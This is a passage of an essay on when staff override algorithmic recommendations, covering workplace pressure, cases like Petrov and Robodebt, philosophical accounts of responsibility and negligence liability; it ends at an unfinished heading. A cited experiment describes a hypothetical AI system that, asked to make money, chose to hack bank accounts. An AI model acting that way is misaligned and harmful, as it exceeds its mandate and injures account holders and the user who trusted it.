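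Politicians have repeated similar accounts. According to MeriTalk, Senator Markey told a Senate hearing in October 2025 about nurses who needed permission from a supervisor "three floors away" and health workers sanctioned for departing from an algorithm. The quoted remarks don't name a hospital, so nobody can check the rule or hear the employer's explanation. Liz Ortega, a member of the California State Assembly, also relayed what workers had told her. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, she describes a "double bind" in which nurses are blamed if they follow bad advice and risk retaliation if they override it.

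People may follow a recommendation they disagree with just because overriding it is inconvenient, even if no one threatens them. Suppose a nurse gets ten sepsis alerts in a shift and can tell that eight are false. Drawing blood takes five minutes, while overriding an alert means finding a doctor and explaining the case, which takes fifteen. Following all ten alerts takes 50 minutes, while overriding the eight false ones and drawing blood for the other two takes 130. A busy nurse will draw blood from eight patients who don't need it, even with a friendly supervisor.

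A permission rule can also help the nurse. The doctor may know something she doesn't, and if the override goes wrong, the doctor will have approved it. Whether that is worth the wait depends on how urgent the decision is and how often the doctor changes the nurse's mind. But if the hospital valued second opinions in themselves, it should also want them on some of the alerts that nurses follow. Under the rule Beebe described, she needed no approval to act on a warning she believed was false.

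The hotline workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to close "mandatory" cases, but they still closed many of them. Requiring permission doesn't by itself stop people from disagreeing, and a supervisor in the same office may be much easier to persuade than one on another floor.

### Overrides that need a written reason

Poland began profiling unemployed people in 2014. Software sorted each person into one of three groups based on their answers to 24 questions, and the group determined what help the job centre could offer. Counsellors could accept the result without justification but had to justify changing it. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a 2015 report by the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon Foundation, reports that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles.

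Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk of further violence to a woman who has reported a violent partner. A police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that guides how much protection the woman gets. The officer can raise that level but must give a reason. A 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept the software's result in 95% of cases. Eticas did not have full access to the system's data, so this figure is less certain than an official count would be.

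These numbers may be evidence of pressure, but override rates can also be low because counsellors agree with most results. For example, two job centres could both have an override rate of 1%. At the first, counsellors disagree with 1% of the results and change all of them. At the second, which has a problem with paperwork, they disagree with 20% but change only one in twenty of those because they don't have time to write the reasons.

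In the version of the Spanish system that Eticas audited, officers could raise the risk level but not lower it. Some of the 95% may therefore be cases in which an officer thought the risk level was too high but had no way to record that. Such cases would result from the system's rules and can't show whether officers were afraid to use the power they had.

An override can also go unrecorded. A counsellor who thinks someone is in the wrong group might record an ambiguous answer differently so that the software assigns the group the counsellor prefers. This would count as agreement in the official data, so the true rate of disagreement in Poland could be higher than 0.58% even if every number in the database is correct.

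Panoptykon's explanations for why counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles included lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Removing the requirement to give a written reason should make a large difference if counsellors lacked time, but little if they believed the computer. An employment office could test this by waiving the requirement for a random half of cases, then comparing how many profiles counsellors changed and whether the changes helped people find work. Without some comparison of this kind, the low rate justifies little more than further investigation.

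Rejecting a recommendation is sometimes less work than following it. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Curtis and colleagues, 2025), a family doctor described clicking quickly through alarms and warnings to get rid of them. With that design, dismissing a recommendation takes a second, which is less time than acting on it. The organisation that designs the screen decides which choice is easier, so people trying to save effort can be pushed towards either one.

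### Standing with colleagues and patients

A radiologist might fear looking arrogant for rejecting the software's recommendation, or gullible for following it. There is very little direct evidence on how colleagues see a professional who rejects AI advice in everyday work.

The closest evidence on rejection comes from the chemotherapy experiment, in which the German physicians seemed to share some of the public's dislike of overrides. But they were judging whether a decision that had injured a patient met professional standards, while coworkers usually judge each other's decisions when there is no injury or legal question.

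In contrast, another experiment suggests that clinicians respect a doctor less for relying on AI than for working without it. In *Peer Perceptions of Clinicians Using Generative AI in Medical Decision-Making* (2025), Yang and colleagues asked 276 clinicians to assess a fictional physician. On a seven-point scale of clinical skill, they gave the physician an average of 5.93 when the story mentioned no AI, 4.99 when the physician used generative AI to verify a decision, and 3.79 when the physician relied on it as the main tool. However, none of the stories described a physician rejecting an AI recommendation, so the study doesn't show how the same clinicians would have judged an override.

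Patients could react differently if they see the recommendation too. One family doctor told Stroud and colleagues that showing patients what the computer had flagged helped persuade them to have more tests, because the idea no longer came from the doctor alone. The same screen might make it harder to tell a patient that the tests were unnecessary. This is a guess based on one doctor's remark, but it would be easy to study.

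In interviews, clinicians often express worry about responsibility, but rarely about disagreement specifically. In 2022, Stroud and colleagues interviewed 42 physicians in one American health system about hypothetical psychiatric tools, including one that suggested diagnoses and one that flagged suicide risk. The physicians named legal liability among the risks to themselves, along with extra work and the danger that a tool would mislead their judgement. Because the tools were hypothetical, the physicians were not describing reprimands or lawsuits that had happened.

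Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, interviewed 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians between November 2025 and February 2026. Accountability was again a main theme, and the researchers concluded that hospitals need policies on how staff may challenge or override AI outputs and how to document it. Here too, some participants may have been talking about systems they expected to use one day. Without rules, clinicians have to guess whether a manager would object to disagreement, so it could feel risky even where no manager would.

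The radiologists who felt vulnerable about contradicting their bleed detector were worried about the law rather than their standing at work. Operators may well care a great deal about that standing, even if researchers haven't measured it.

### Two dissenters who were right

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. The satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he had doubts about the system, which was new. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

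Petrov said in interviews years later that his superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for not keeping the operations log during the alarm. He said he had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. He believed that rewarding him would have embarrassed the people responsible for the system. Officially, the reprimand was for paperwork, not for the override. Amber Lynch's case is ambiguous in the same way, because her employer could cite late documents as well as missed targets. Busy people nearly always have some lapse on file, which gives an employer a respectable reason to punish a dissenter and makes it hard to prove that it was a pretext.

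Staff objected to Australia's Robodebt scheme itself, not just to its result in one case. From 2015 the government used automated data-matching to find people who might have received too much welfare. The scheme often took someone's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. If a person earned A$26,000 in six months of work and was then unemployed for six months, averaging gave A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the person appeared to have hidden earnings in every fortnight when they truthfully reported none. The government then expected the person to disprove the debt.

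The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and recorded warnings from inside the government. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that raising debts by averaging income might not be lawful. In early 2017, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at the Department of Human Services, wrote to the head of her department that the new process had dropped checks staff used to make, and that people were receiving debts they didn't owe. The government kept raising debts by averaging until November 2019.

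The clearest harm to Taylor was futility, because the scheme continued for more than two years after she documented a fault. Overriding a recommendation at least changes the outcome for one person, but someone who objects to the system may change nothing and still have to work with it. Staff at naviHealth had a similar experience when they complained in 2021 about denials for patients on intravenous antibiotics. Ross and Herman report that a supervisor told the staff that the physician reviewer wasn't necessarily reading everything they wrote, and asked them to keep documenting cases as well as they could. A senior manager later said the company had been unaware of the complaints.

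Petrov and Taylor are famous partly because they were right. Someone who wrongly dismissed a warning, or complained about a system that worked, would be less likely to be remembered as courageous. The two cases show that an organisation can lose something valuable by ignoring dissent, but not that dissenters are usually right.

### Why employers monitor adherence

An employer who never looked at overrides would be careless, because some do harm, as many of those by the bail judges and hiring managers did. David Simon of the California Hospital Association objects in Capitol Weekly that a bill against retaliation would shield a clinician from correction after a harmful override.

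Fairness is another argument for comparing each coordinator's decisions with a common prediction. Suppose two patients have the same fracture, general health and help at home, but a strict coordinator gives one 14 days of care and a generous coordinator gives the other 25. The difference has nothing to do with need. A manager can find such differences much faster by comparing decisions with the prediction than by reading every file.

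Cost is also a legitimate concern, up to a point. UnitedHealth Group points out that Congress wanted private Medicare plans to control spending, and that the federal agency that oversees them accepts reviews of whether care is necessary as a way to do this. Even Ross and Herman note that nursing homes profited for decades from unnecessarily long stays. One former coordinator supported the software because most patients want to go home and have a lower risk of infection there.

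None of this justifies treating the prediction as the correct answer. Equal treatment means giving similar care to patients with similar needs, and patients with similar data in the software may have different needs. A federal judge held in *Fox v. Bowen* (1987) that Medicare patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for therapy. The Medicare agency likewise told Ross and Herman that a predicted length of stay can't be the sole basis for ending care. In one training document, naviHealth suggested asking nursing homes why this patient would be any different, which is a fair question if the coordinator's manager will accept a good answer.

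According to the company, supervisors responded to a missed target only by asking for reasons, but former employees say the reasons made no difference. The personnel records that the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce could help settle this. If coordinators with well-documented medical grounds for longer stays received the same warnings as those with none, the company was penalising disagreement itself. If the warnings went mainly to coordinators who couldn't explain their decisions, the company was acting as a competent employer should.

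## How moral responsibility divides between operator, organisation and developer

A manager who wants to correct bad overrides without punishing disagreement has to know which overrides deserve blame. Philosophers usually blame someone for an outcome only if the person had some control over it and knew what they were doing, or could at least have found out. If an infusion pump jams at full flow, the nurse using it does not meet the control condition. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the vial does not meet the knowledge condition, unless the mistake was easy to spot.

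After something goes wrong, people who defend the software often point out that a human made the final decision. They seem to have an argument like this in mind:

1. The operator had the last word.
2. Whoever has the last word controls the outcome.
3. Whoever controls the outcome is fully responsible for it.
4. So the operator is fully responsible for the outcome.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But the argument never mentions knowledge, and each premise has problems of its own.

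### Whether the operator had the last word

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what a person needs in order to oversee an AI system effectively. They list four conditions:

- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including what they could do about it.
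- *Self-control*: the person can choose a course of action and carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to do the job properly.

On their account, the first three also make a person morally responsible. If a human check is useless because the checker has no information or no real power, the checker isn't responsible for its failure, so an employer can't set up a sham check and then fairly blame the person who performed it.

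Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a choice that only seems to make a difference, such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work. They distinguish it from a real but unattractive option. The cancer nurse Melissa Beebe could override a sepsis alert only if a doctor agreed, so she couldn't make the final decision alone. A care coordinator who can approve a longer stay does have that power, even though using it means missing a target. Because the target discourages disagreement, it may reduce the coordinator's blame for giving in, but it doesn't remove it.

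People's own sense of responsibility is a poor guide to whether they had a real choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people watch over a simulated delivery drone in ten emergencies. Each participant could choose from six, four, two or one of six possible actions, with the rest greyed out by the software. Participants with a single action felt less responsible than the others. They could still reject it, but people in every group almost never rejected everything on offer. Those with two actions felt no less responsible than those with six, as far as the study could detect.

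However, the researchers had arranged the last emergency so that the drone would crash whatever participants did. When participants rated their responsibility right afterwards, those with two or more actions to choose from felt more responsible. It seems a second option can make people feel more responsible even when it cannot change the outcome, and Faas and colleagues warn that designers may therefore be tempted to offer pseudo-choices.

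### Whether the last word gives control

In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the crash to show how little control a person with the final say can have. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left the flying to two fairly junior pilots, who had mostly flown highly automated Airbus planes. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose.

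The wing's angle to the oncoming air then became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right correction, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Raising the nose made the stall worse but silenced the warning. To save the plane, the pilots would have had to disagree with the warning and keep the nose down. Neither pilot could tell from his control stick what the other was doing, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. Airbus already knew that ice could block the sensors on this model and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones.

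American news reports nonetheless concentrated on the pilots. This fits a long-standing US rule that the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. Elish argues that automation has spread control over a flight among many people while responsibility has stayed with the pilot. She compares the pilots to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A *moral crumple zone* instead protects the reputation of the technology, at the expense of the nearest human.

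On her account, the pilots were partly to blame, because they had the time to recover and should have had the knowledge. She objects that public blame fell only on them. Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave patients repeated doses. The manufacturer was blamed. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had already spent months looking for the cause by the time the press reported the accidents. When people look for a culprit quickly, they are more likely to blame the person who last touched the controls.

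An operator can have control over each case while the organisation controls how often cases go wrong. Imagine a radiologist who wrongly dismisses four of every 100 correct flags at a comfortable pace, and ten of every 100 after the hospital speeds up the work. The radiologist could have looked again at any one of those ten scans, and so had control over each, but the hospital controlled whether there were about four mistakes or about ten. Nobody can tell which six of the ten resulted from the faster pace. A committee that examines one scan at a time will therefore find the radiologist's mistake every time, but may never find that the hospital made a mistake by speeding up the work.

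The recommendation itself can also weaken a person's control over the decision. Crompton (2021), in *The decision-point-dilemma*, cites research showing that decision support can greatly influence its users. A judge who has seen a high risk score still makes the decision, but may no longer be able to tell what they would have thought without it. The judge can reject the score, and experienced people do. But because the score can influence the judge, a court that shows it before the judge has read the file bears some responsibility for what the judge then overlooks.

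### Whether control makes someone fully responsible

Even if the operator had real control, the third premise would still be too strong, because several people can control the same outcome. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named this difficulty the problem of many hands. Like Bovens, he preferred to judge individuals separately, by asking what each person caused and whether they acted freely and knowingly.

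*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) explains how to apply that test. A person can be one cause of a disaster without being its most important cause or responsible for all of it. Describing the outcome more precisely also helps. There may be no good answer to who caused a patient's brain damage, but it may be possible to name the person who decided that radiologists would not see earlier scans.

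The test also rules out some excuses. An operator might say, "If I hadn't followed the recommendation, someone else would have." Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one person, it works for each of the others too, and then nobody is responsible. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all their options. We should then judge them on their choice among the options they had.

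The word "fully" in the third premise suggests that responsibility is a fixed amount, so that any share given to the hospital must reduce the radiologist's. Compensation works this way, because the victim should receive a certain sum only once, but blame doesn't have to. If a surgeon and an anaesthetist both arrive drunk, neither becomes half as blameworthy because of the other. Sterz and colleagues likewise allow that an operator and a deployer can both be responsible for the same risk, if both had the power, knowledge and self-control to deal with it.

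Many people seem to treat blame as something to divide among the parties. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. One version added a developer who had skipped the safety tests. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame the developer without blaming anyone else less. Yet they blamed the user less than did participants whose story left out the developer, even though the user in the developer version had also left the system unsupervised. An investigation that never mentions the developer may therefore make the operator look more blameworthy.

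The last-word argument therefore supports only the conclusion that an operator who had a real choice and enough information is responsible for how they made that choice.

### The responsibility gap and its critics

Sometimes nobody seems to meet the conditions for blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the *responsibility gap*. He was writing about machines that keep learning while in use and so may do things that nobody could have predicted or prevented. If responsibility requires knowledge and control, we must either do without such machines or accept that sometimes no human is responsible for what they do.

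Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that there are at least four responsibility gaps and that simple software can also contribute to them.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame for the harm | Nobody involved could have predicted or prevented the error |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
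| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their actions to the public | An agency relies on a private company's system that outsiders can't examine |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of one's duty to prevent harm, and the motivation to act on it | Managers consider only the technical benefits |

Only the first gap is about blame. Disagreement can narrow the second gap, because a radiologist who overrides a flag after comparing two scans can explain the decision to the patient, whereas one who follows a flag without understanding it can only say that the software raised it.

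The Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!* gives an example of the culpability gap. A company uses recruitment software that an independent body has certified as free of bias, but the software is biased against people with a rare combination of characteristics, such as a particular race and gender. Everyone could easily miss this. If a test of 1,000 applicants includes only ten such people and the software wrongly rejects three of them, that may look like bad luck. With an ordinary error rate of 10%, three or more wrong rejections in ten would happen by chance about 7% of the time.

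A common proposal is to let a human make the final decision, so that somebody is responsible for it. But the recruiter may be no better placed than the certifier to notice the bias. If nobody meets the conditions for blame and nobody takes the blame for the rejection, there is a responsibility gap. Putting a person in charge may only replace that gap with a moral crumple zone, in which the company blames the recruiter, who still doesn't meet those conditions.

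Several philosophers doubt that the gap exists. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that a military commander can control whether an autonomous weapon causes harm without controlling each thing it does, and can be responsible because they are in command. The same reasoning applies to hospital managers. They can't predict which bleed the detector will miss, but they know it will miss some, and they can order a second reading or switch the detector off. Thompson similarly holds that executives can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that such mistakes were likely.

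In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that our ways of holding people and things responsible are varied and flexible enough to cope with new technology. We can demand an explanation, criticise someone's judgement or insist on a correction without first finding a single culprit who meets every condition for responsibility. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, also think that philosophers have been too quick to announce shortfalls in individual responsibility, though they were writing about joint action in general. *Responsibility assignment won’t solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (2022) questions whether "responsibility" is a useful term for these problems at all.

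Himmelreich's argument seems right about most of the systems in use in hospitals and courts. A hospital can measure a bleed detector's error rate, so its managers can't claim that misses surprised them. The argument works less well for the biased recruitment software, at least at first. The company knew that some errors would happen, but it had no reason to expect that they would fall on one small group. Once the software has wrongly rejected 60 of 200 applicants from that group, chance is no longer a believable explanation. A company that never found out because it kept no records would then be to blame for its ignorance.

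This leaves some harms for which nobody deserves blame, as also happens in medicine without software. The victim may still need an explanation, an apology and help. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, propose that the parties involved voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms that were not strictly their fault. The proposal is generous, but those with the least power may find it hardest to refuse. A nurse who volunteers before the hospital does may just be taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

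### Why people blame the model, and why most philosophers don't

Most philosophers think blaming a model makes no more sense than blaming a car for breaking down. Blame addresses someone who can understand a moral reason, could have acted on it, and can feel guilt or make amends. A bleed detector can do none of this. Its developer can retrain it or withdraw it, but that is repair rather than punishment. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) defends this detached attitude even towards AI systems that act as agents, and concludes that such systems don't undermine our practice of holding people responsible.

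Among the dissenters, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that software can be a moral agent without having a mind. They thought we could trace good and bad effects to software, and correct or delete it accordingly, while reserving full responsibility for humans. Tigard also thinks we can include machines in some of our responsibility practices. Much of this dispute is about terminology, because neither position excuses the people who built or installed the software. The question may become harder as systems get better at discussing moral reasons, though a system could discuss a reason without caring about it.

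Members of the public are much more willing to blame AI. Carro and Lagnado found that when the user in the banking story asked only for money and the system chose to hack accounts, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 on average and the user's at 45. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, the averages were 47 for the AI and 87 for the user. The AI carried out the hack in both cases, so participants seem to have cared about who chose to do wrong.

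Carro and Lagnado also review earlier experiments, whose results vary with the setting. In some studies of self-driving cars, people blamed the system more than the human, the reverse of Avery's result. In one healthcare study people blamed the two similarly, and in one agricultural study they blamed a robot less than a human who made the same decision. Whether AI generally draws blame away from operators is still unknown.

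Participants in the drone experiment held the AI and its developer about equally responsible. Faas and colleagues see a danger in this, because people who regard an AI system as a moral agent may assume its recommendation already takes the ethics into account. An overseer who believes that might not raise a moral objection.

### Whether overriding makes a person more responsible

One view is that an operator who overrides a recommendation becomes solely responsible for the decision. The opposing view is that following the recommendation is just as much a choice.

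In *Owning Decisions* (2024), Zeiser argues that decision-support tools make it hard to tell whose value judgements a decision reflects. A tool that recommends bail has to weigh a defendant's freedom against public safety, and a judge who follows it may never have considered that balance. But a judge who overrides the tool because the defendant would lose their job after a week in jail has clearly made a value judgement, which we can attribute to the judge and praise or criticise them for.

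This shows that the dissenter's values are easier to identify, but not that the follower has less to answer for. A judge who never considered the balance may have neglected part of the job.

The causal argument for treating overriding and following a recommendation differently is also weak. Whether a radiologist overrides a correct flag and the patient misses treatment, or follows a false alarm and the patient is treated needlessly, a different decision would have prevented the harm. The developer contributed to the needless treatment by supplying the false alarm, but this only gives the patient someone else to blame and doesn't make the radiologist's reading any more careful. The radiologist may not be the only cause of the missed treatment either, because a hospital that tolerated a month of false alarms has taught its staff to dismiss flags.

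Carro and Lagnado also tested a story in which a human followed an AI's instruction to make money by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the human's blame at about 87 and the AI's at about 57. They evidently didn't think obeying a machine was much of an excuse. But hacking bank accounts is obviously wrong, whereas most recommendations concern uncertain facts, on which following a reliable system is often sensible.

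Reliability does justify treating some dissenters more harshly. In the earlier set of 1,000 invented scans, the system was right in 71% of its disagreements with the radiologist. Somebody who overrode it without thinking would therefore be wrong in 71% of those disputes, compared with 29% for somebody who followed it without thinking. Both are careless, but the person who overrides it takes a much bigger risk with patients. If a different system were wrong in most disputes, the person who followed it without thinking would be more to blame. The extra blame comes from the greater risk, not from the disagreement itself.

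Following an algorithm's recommendations can also do harm on a larger scale. Adensamer and colleagues call the bias of individual decision-makers "retail bias" and the bias that one system spreads across everyone it processes "wholesale bias". A prejudiced caseworker harms people in one caseload, whereas an agency that follows a biased system harms people in every caseload, and each employee can truthfully say that they contributed only a little.

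### Four cases

A radiologist carefully compares a spot flagged by an algorithm with an older scan and finds what looks like the same fleck of calcium. She writes this down and overrides the algorithm, reporting the scan as normal, but the patient has a bleed.

**A careless override that turns out well.** A colleague dismisses a flag without looking at it, and the patient is fine.

Most people accept that we shouldn't blame anyone for what was beyond their control. If they are right, the first radiologist deserves no blame and the second deserves some. In practice, only the first is likely to face an inquiry. Thomas Nagel's essay *Moral Luck* (1979) is about this conflict. He describes a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked and kills a child who runs into the road. The driver will blame himself for the death. If no child had appeared, he would have been just as negligent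 but would have had little to reproach himself with. Nagel didn't think we could simply drop either reaction. He argued that if we stopped judging people for everything that depends on luck, there might be very little left to judge.

For a hospital the choice is easier, because it has to decide what to do about the next patient. The radiologist who overrode the system in the 40 disputes that involved an older scan was right in 30 and wrong in 10. The 10 mistakes came from the same policy as the 30 successes, and the hospital should want that policy to continue. The radiologist who overrode it in 100 cases that merely felt special was right in 40. Those 40 successes need correction as much as the 60 mistakes, but the hospital won't examine them if it reviews only bad outcomes.

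A bad outcome is still evidence about how careful someone was. If half of all overrides were careful and half careless, with error rates of 25% and 60% respectively, then learning that an override had gone wrong would raise the chance that it was careless from 50% to roughly 70%. That is a good reason to read the radiologist's notes, but it isn't enough to condemn someone whose notes show that they compared the scans.

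The careful radiologist may feel terrible anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this *agent-regret*, the distress of having caused harm, even without fault. It would be strange to feel nothing, and the radiologist may reasonably want to apologise. A colleague can respect that feeling without agreeing that the radiologist did wrong.

An operator may follow a recommendation despite serious doubt. For example, software calculates that a claimant owes a large welfare debt, but the claimant's payslips, which the software never received, show that the debt is wrong. The caseworker confirms it anyway because changing it would mean filling in a long form.

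The caseworker had both knowledge and control, so she deserves more blame than a colleague who honestly believed the calculation. She can't excuse herself by saying that the software recommended the decision, because she didn't rely on the software. But doubt alone isn't enough to condemn someone who follows a recommendation. A physician may feel uneasy about a recommendation but give way because the system is nearly always right in such cases. Unlike the caseworker, who ignored the evidence, that physician has weighed it.

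Even if the caseworker has no power to change the debt, she may have a duty to speak up. The strength of that duty depends on how bad the harm would be, how good her evidence is, what she would risk by speaking up, and whether anyone could act on what she said. The business ethicist Richard De George argued that employees are obliged to blow the whistle publicly only if they have documented evidence and good reason to think that doing so will bring about the necessary change. Writing an internal note is far less risky than writing to a newspaper, so the conditions for a duty to write one should be much less demanding.

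Speaking up can matter morally even when the harm continues, because it changes what other people know. After Colleen Taylor wrote to the head of her department about Robodebt, the department's leadership could no longer claim not to know about the faults she described. Her warning didn't stop the scheme, but it made those who received it more responsible for what followed.

Fear of losing one's job partly excuses staying silent, but how much depends on what is at stake for the person affected. Beebe drew blood from a patient when she thought it was unnecessary. This was unpleasant but minor, and obeying while saying that she disagreed would have been reasonable. Keeping quiet about a recommendation likely to kill someone would be much harder to excuse. In either case, the employer who made staff afraid to speak bears more responsibility.

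An insurance reviewer sees a recommendation to refuse treatment and clicks a button to confirm it. The reviewer has ten seconds before the next case appears, and the medical file is in another system.

The reviewer lacks what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and perhaps causal power too, since a refusal may have little effect if nobody has time to justify it. Adensamer and colleagues similarly hold that a person can be responsible only if they have the skills and knowledge to question the system's output. The organisation that designed the job, not the reviewer, is to blame for getting this case wrong.

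Responsibility is more complicated to judge over a month, because a reviewer who knows nothing about any one patient still knows that thousands of people are receiving decisions nobody has checked. It is fair to criticise the reviewer for signing statements that they had reviewed each file, or for telling nobody about the problem. That is a smaller and different fault from wrongly refusing one patient's treatment.

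### What each party should answer for

It is fair to ask operators for their reasons, whether they followed the recommendation or overrode it. They should have checked what they could in the time available, and reported it if they had too little time for any real check. They shouldn't have to prove that an override was correct, or answer for errors that nobody in their position could have detected.

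Organisations that deploy a system should answer for the conditions under which people decide, because they chose the system, the pace of work, the targets and the procedure for overriding its recommendations. But blaming the organisation as a whole isn't enough. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, points out that this either treats all its members as equally guilty or excuses them all. He recommends naming particular people to watch for faults in how the organisation works and to make or recommend changes. If false alarms from a hospital's detector have been wearing out the staff for a year, one of those people should have to explain why nothing changed.

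Developers should answer for what they knew, or should have found out, about where their system fails. They should also answer for telling deployers about these weaknesses, including what information the system doesn't receive, and for the screen or alarm through which people use the system. Elish notes that under the certification rules an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, although research shows that people handle such sudden handovers badly. It is therefore only a partial defence for a developer to say that the software worked as designed, because the design may have depended on a person doing something that people can't reliably do.

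## How the law divides liability when a recommendation is followed or rejected

When an injured patient sues, a court has to decide who pays, which is a narrower matter than who deserves blame. In medicine the usual test is negligence. The California Legislature's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis that staff wrote for a vote on an AI bill, lists what an injured person has to prove. For the radiologist who dismissed a correct flag, the list works out like this:

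- *Duty*: the radiologist owed the patient reasonable care. Nobody usually disputes this once a radiologist has taken on a scan.
- *Breach*: the radiologist fell short of the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably careful practitioner in the same circumstances.
- *Causation*: the breach was a substantial factor in the injury, and the injury was foreseeable.
- *Damages*: the patient suffered a real loss, such as medical bills, lost wages or pain.

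The software's recommendation matters most for breach. A flag is evidence of what a careful practitioner would have done, though it doesn't define careful practice. According to Tacconelli and colleagues, courts in the US and Germany once looked mainly at what doctors customarily do, and now ask what a competent physician would do with the knowledge and resources available. A flag is part of that knowledge. The patient's expert will testify that a careful radiologist would have enlarged the spot and looked for an older scan. The radiologist's expert may reply that this detector often mistakes calcium for blood. An American jury then has to choose between the two sides' hired experts.

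The flag can also matter for causation. Suppose the radiologist dismissed it without looking. That was careless, but if a competent radiologist would have looked closely and still seen calcium, the carelessness didn't affect the outcome and the patient may lose the case.

None of this applies to a bail judge, because American judges are immune from damages claims over their judicial decisions. A judge who overrides a risk tool may still face an appeal, criticism in the press or a lost election.

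### Why standard care was the safe choice

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applied negligence law to a physician who gets treatment advice from software. (Tobia and colleagues later tested the paper's warning on mock jurors.) There are eight combinations, because the software recommends either standard or nonstandard care, its advice is either right or wrong for the patient, and the physician either follows it or gives the other treatment.

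| The software recommends | Physician follows | Physician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, and is right | No injury, no liability | Injury, **liable** |
| Standard care, and is wrong | Injury, not liable | No injury, no liability |
| Nonstandard care, and is right | No injury, no liability | Injury, not liable |
| Nonstandard care, and is wrong | Injury, **liable** | No injury, no liability |

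Four of the eight cases end in injury, and the physician is liable only in the two where the patient received nonstandard care. Whether the software recommended that care makes no difference. So in this analysis malpractice law contains no deviation penalty, although mock jurors did impose one.

This can discourage physicians from following good advice. Suppose software recommends an unusual dose for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A physician who always follows it injures 20 patients and may be liable to all 20, while one who gives everyone the standard dose injures 80 and is liable to none. Price and colleagues, quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, concluded that the legally safest use of medical AI was as a "confirmatory tool", which they recognized would waste much of its value.

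### If following the software becomes standard

Two of the eight results would change if competent physicians came to rely on such software. A physician who followed an incorrect recommendation for nonstandard care could say that careful colleagues would have done the same. A physician who rejected a correct one and gave the standard treatment might then be liable.

According to the trade site HealthExec, Price and colleagues expected the law to start protecting physicians who rely on algorithmic recommendations well before it stops protecting those who don't. American courts have a reason to move in that order, because they generally accept a treatment that a respectable minority of physicians use. A physician can therefore be protected in adopting a new practice once a respectable minority has done so, and in keeping the old one until hardly any respectable physicians still follow it, so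 for some years either choice might be safe.

That shift was still incomplete in late 2025. Sara Gerke, one of the three, told Medical Economics (2025) that confirmation remained the safest use of AI, though she thought jurors might be more willing than the courts to treat reliance on it as reasonable. Her team also ran focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons. Another article in Medical Economics (2025) reports that the surgeons mostly accepted final responsibility. They did not yet regard AI as part of the standard of care, but many expected it to become so.

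The matrix fits a choice between two treatments better than it fits reading a scan. A physician choosing a dose can ignore the recommendation and give the standard dose. A radiologist deciding whether a flagged spot is blood has a standard method for examining it but no standard answer to use instead. This may be part of why so many radiologists feel exposed to liability when they contradict their detector.

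Even where using AI becomes standard practice, following its every recommendation probably won't. No court would excuse a physician for giving penicillin to a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy because the software suggested it. It is still unclear how much checking the law will expect, and whether it will push physicians who doubt a recommendation to follow it or reject it. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) describes the worry that physicians will follow the AI against their own judgement because they know a court will compare them, in hindsight, with what the AI could do.

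### Writing down the reason

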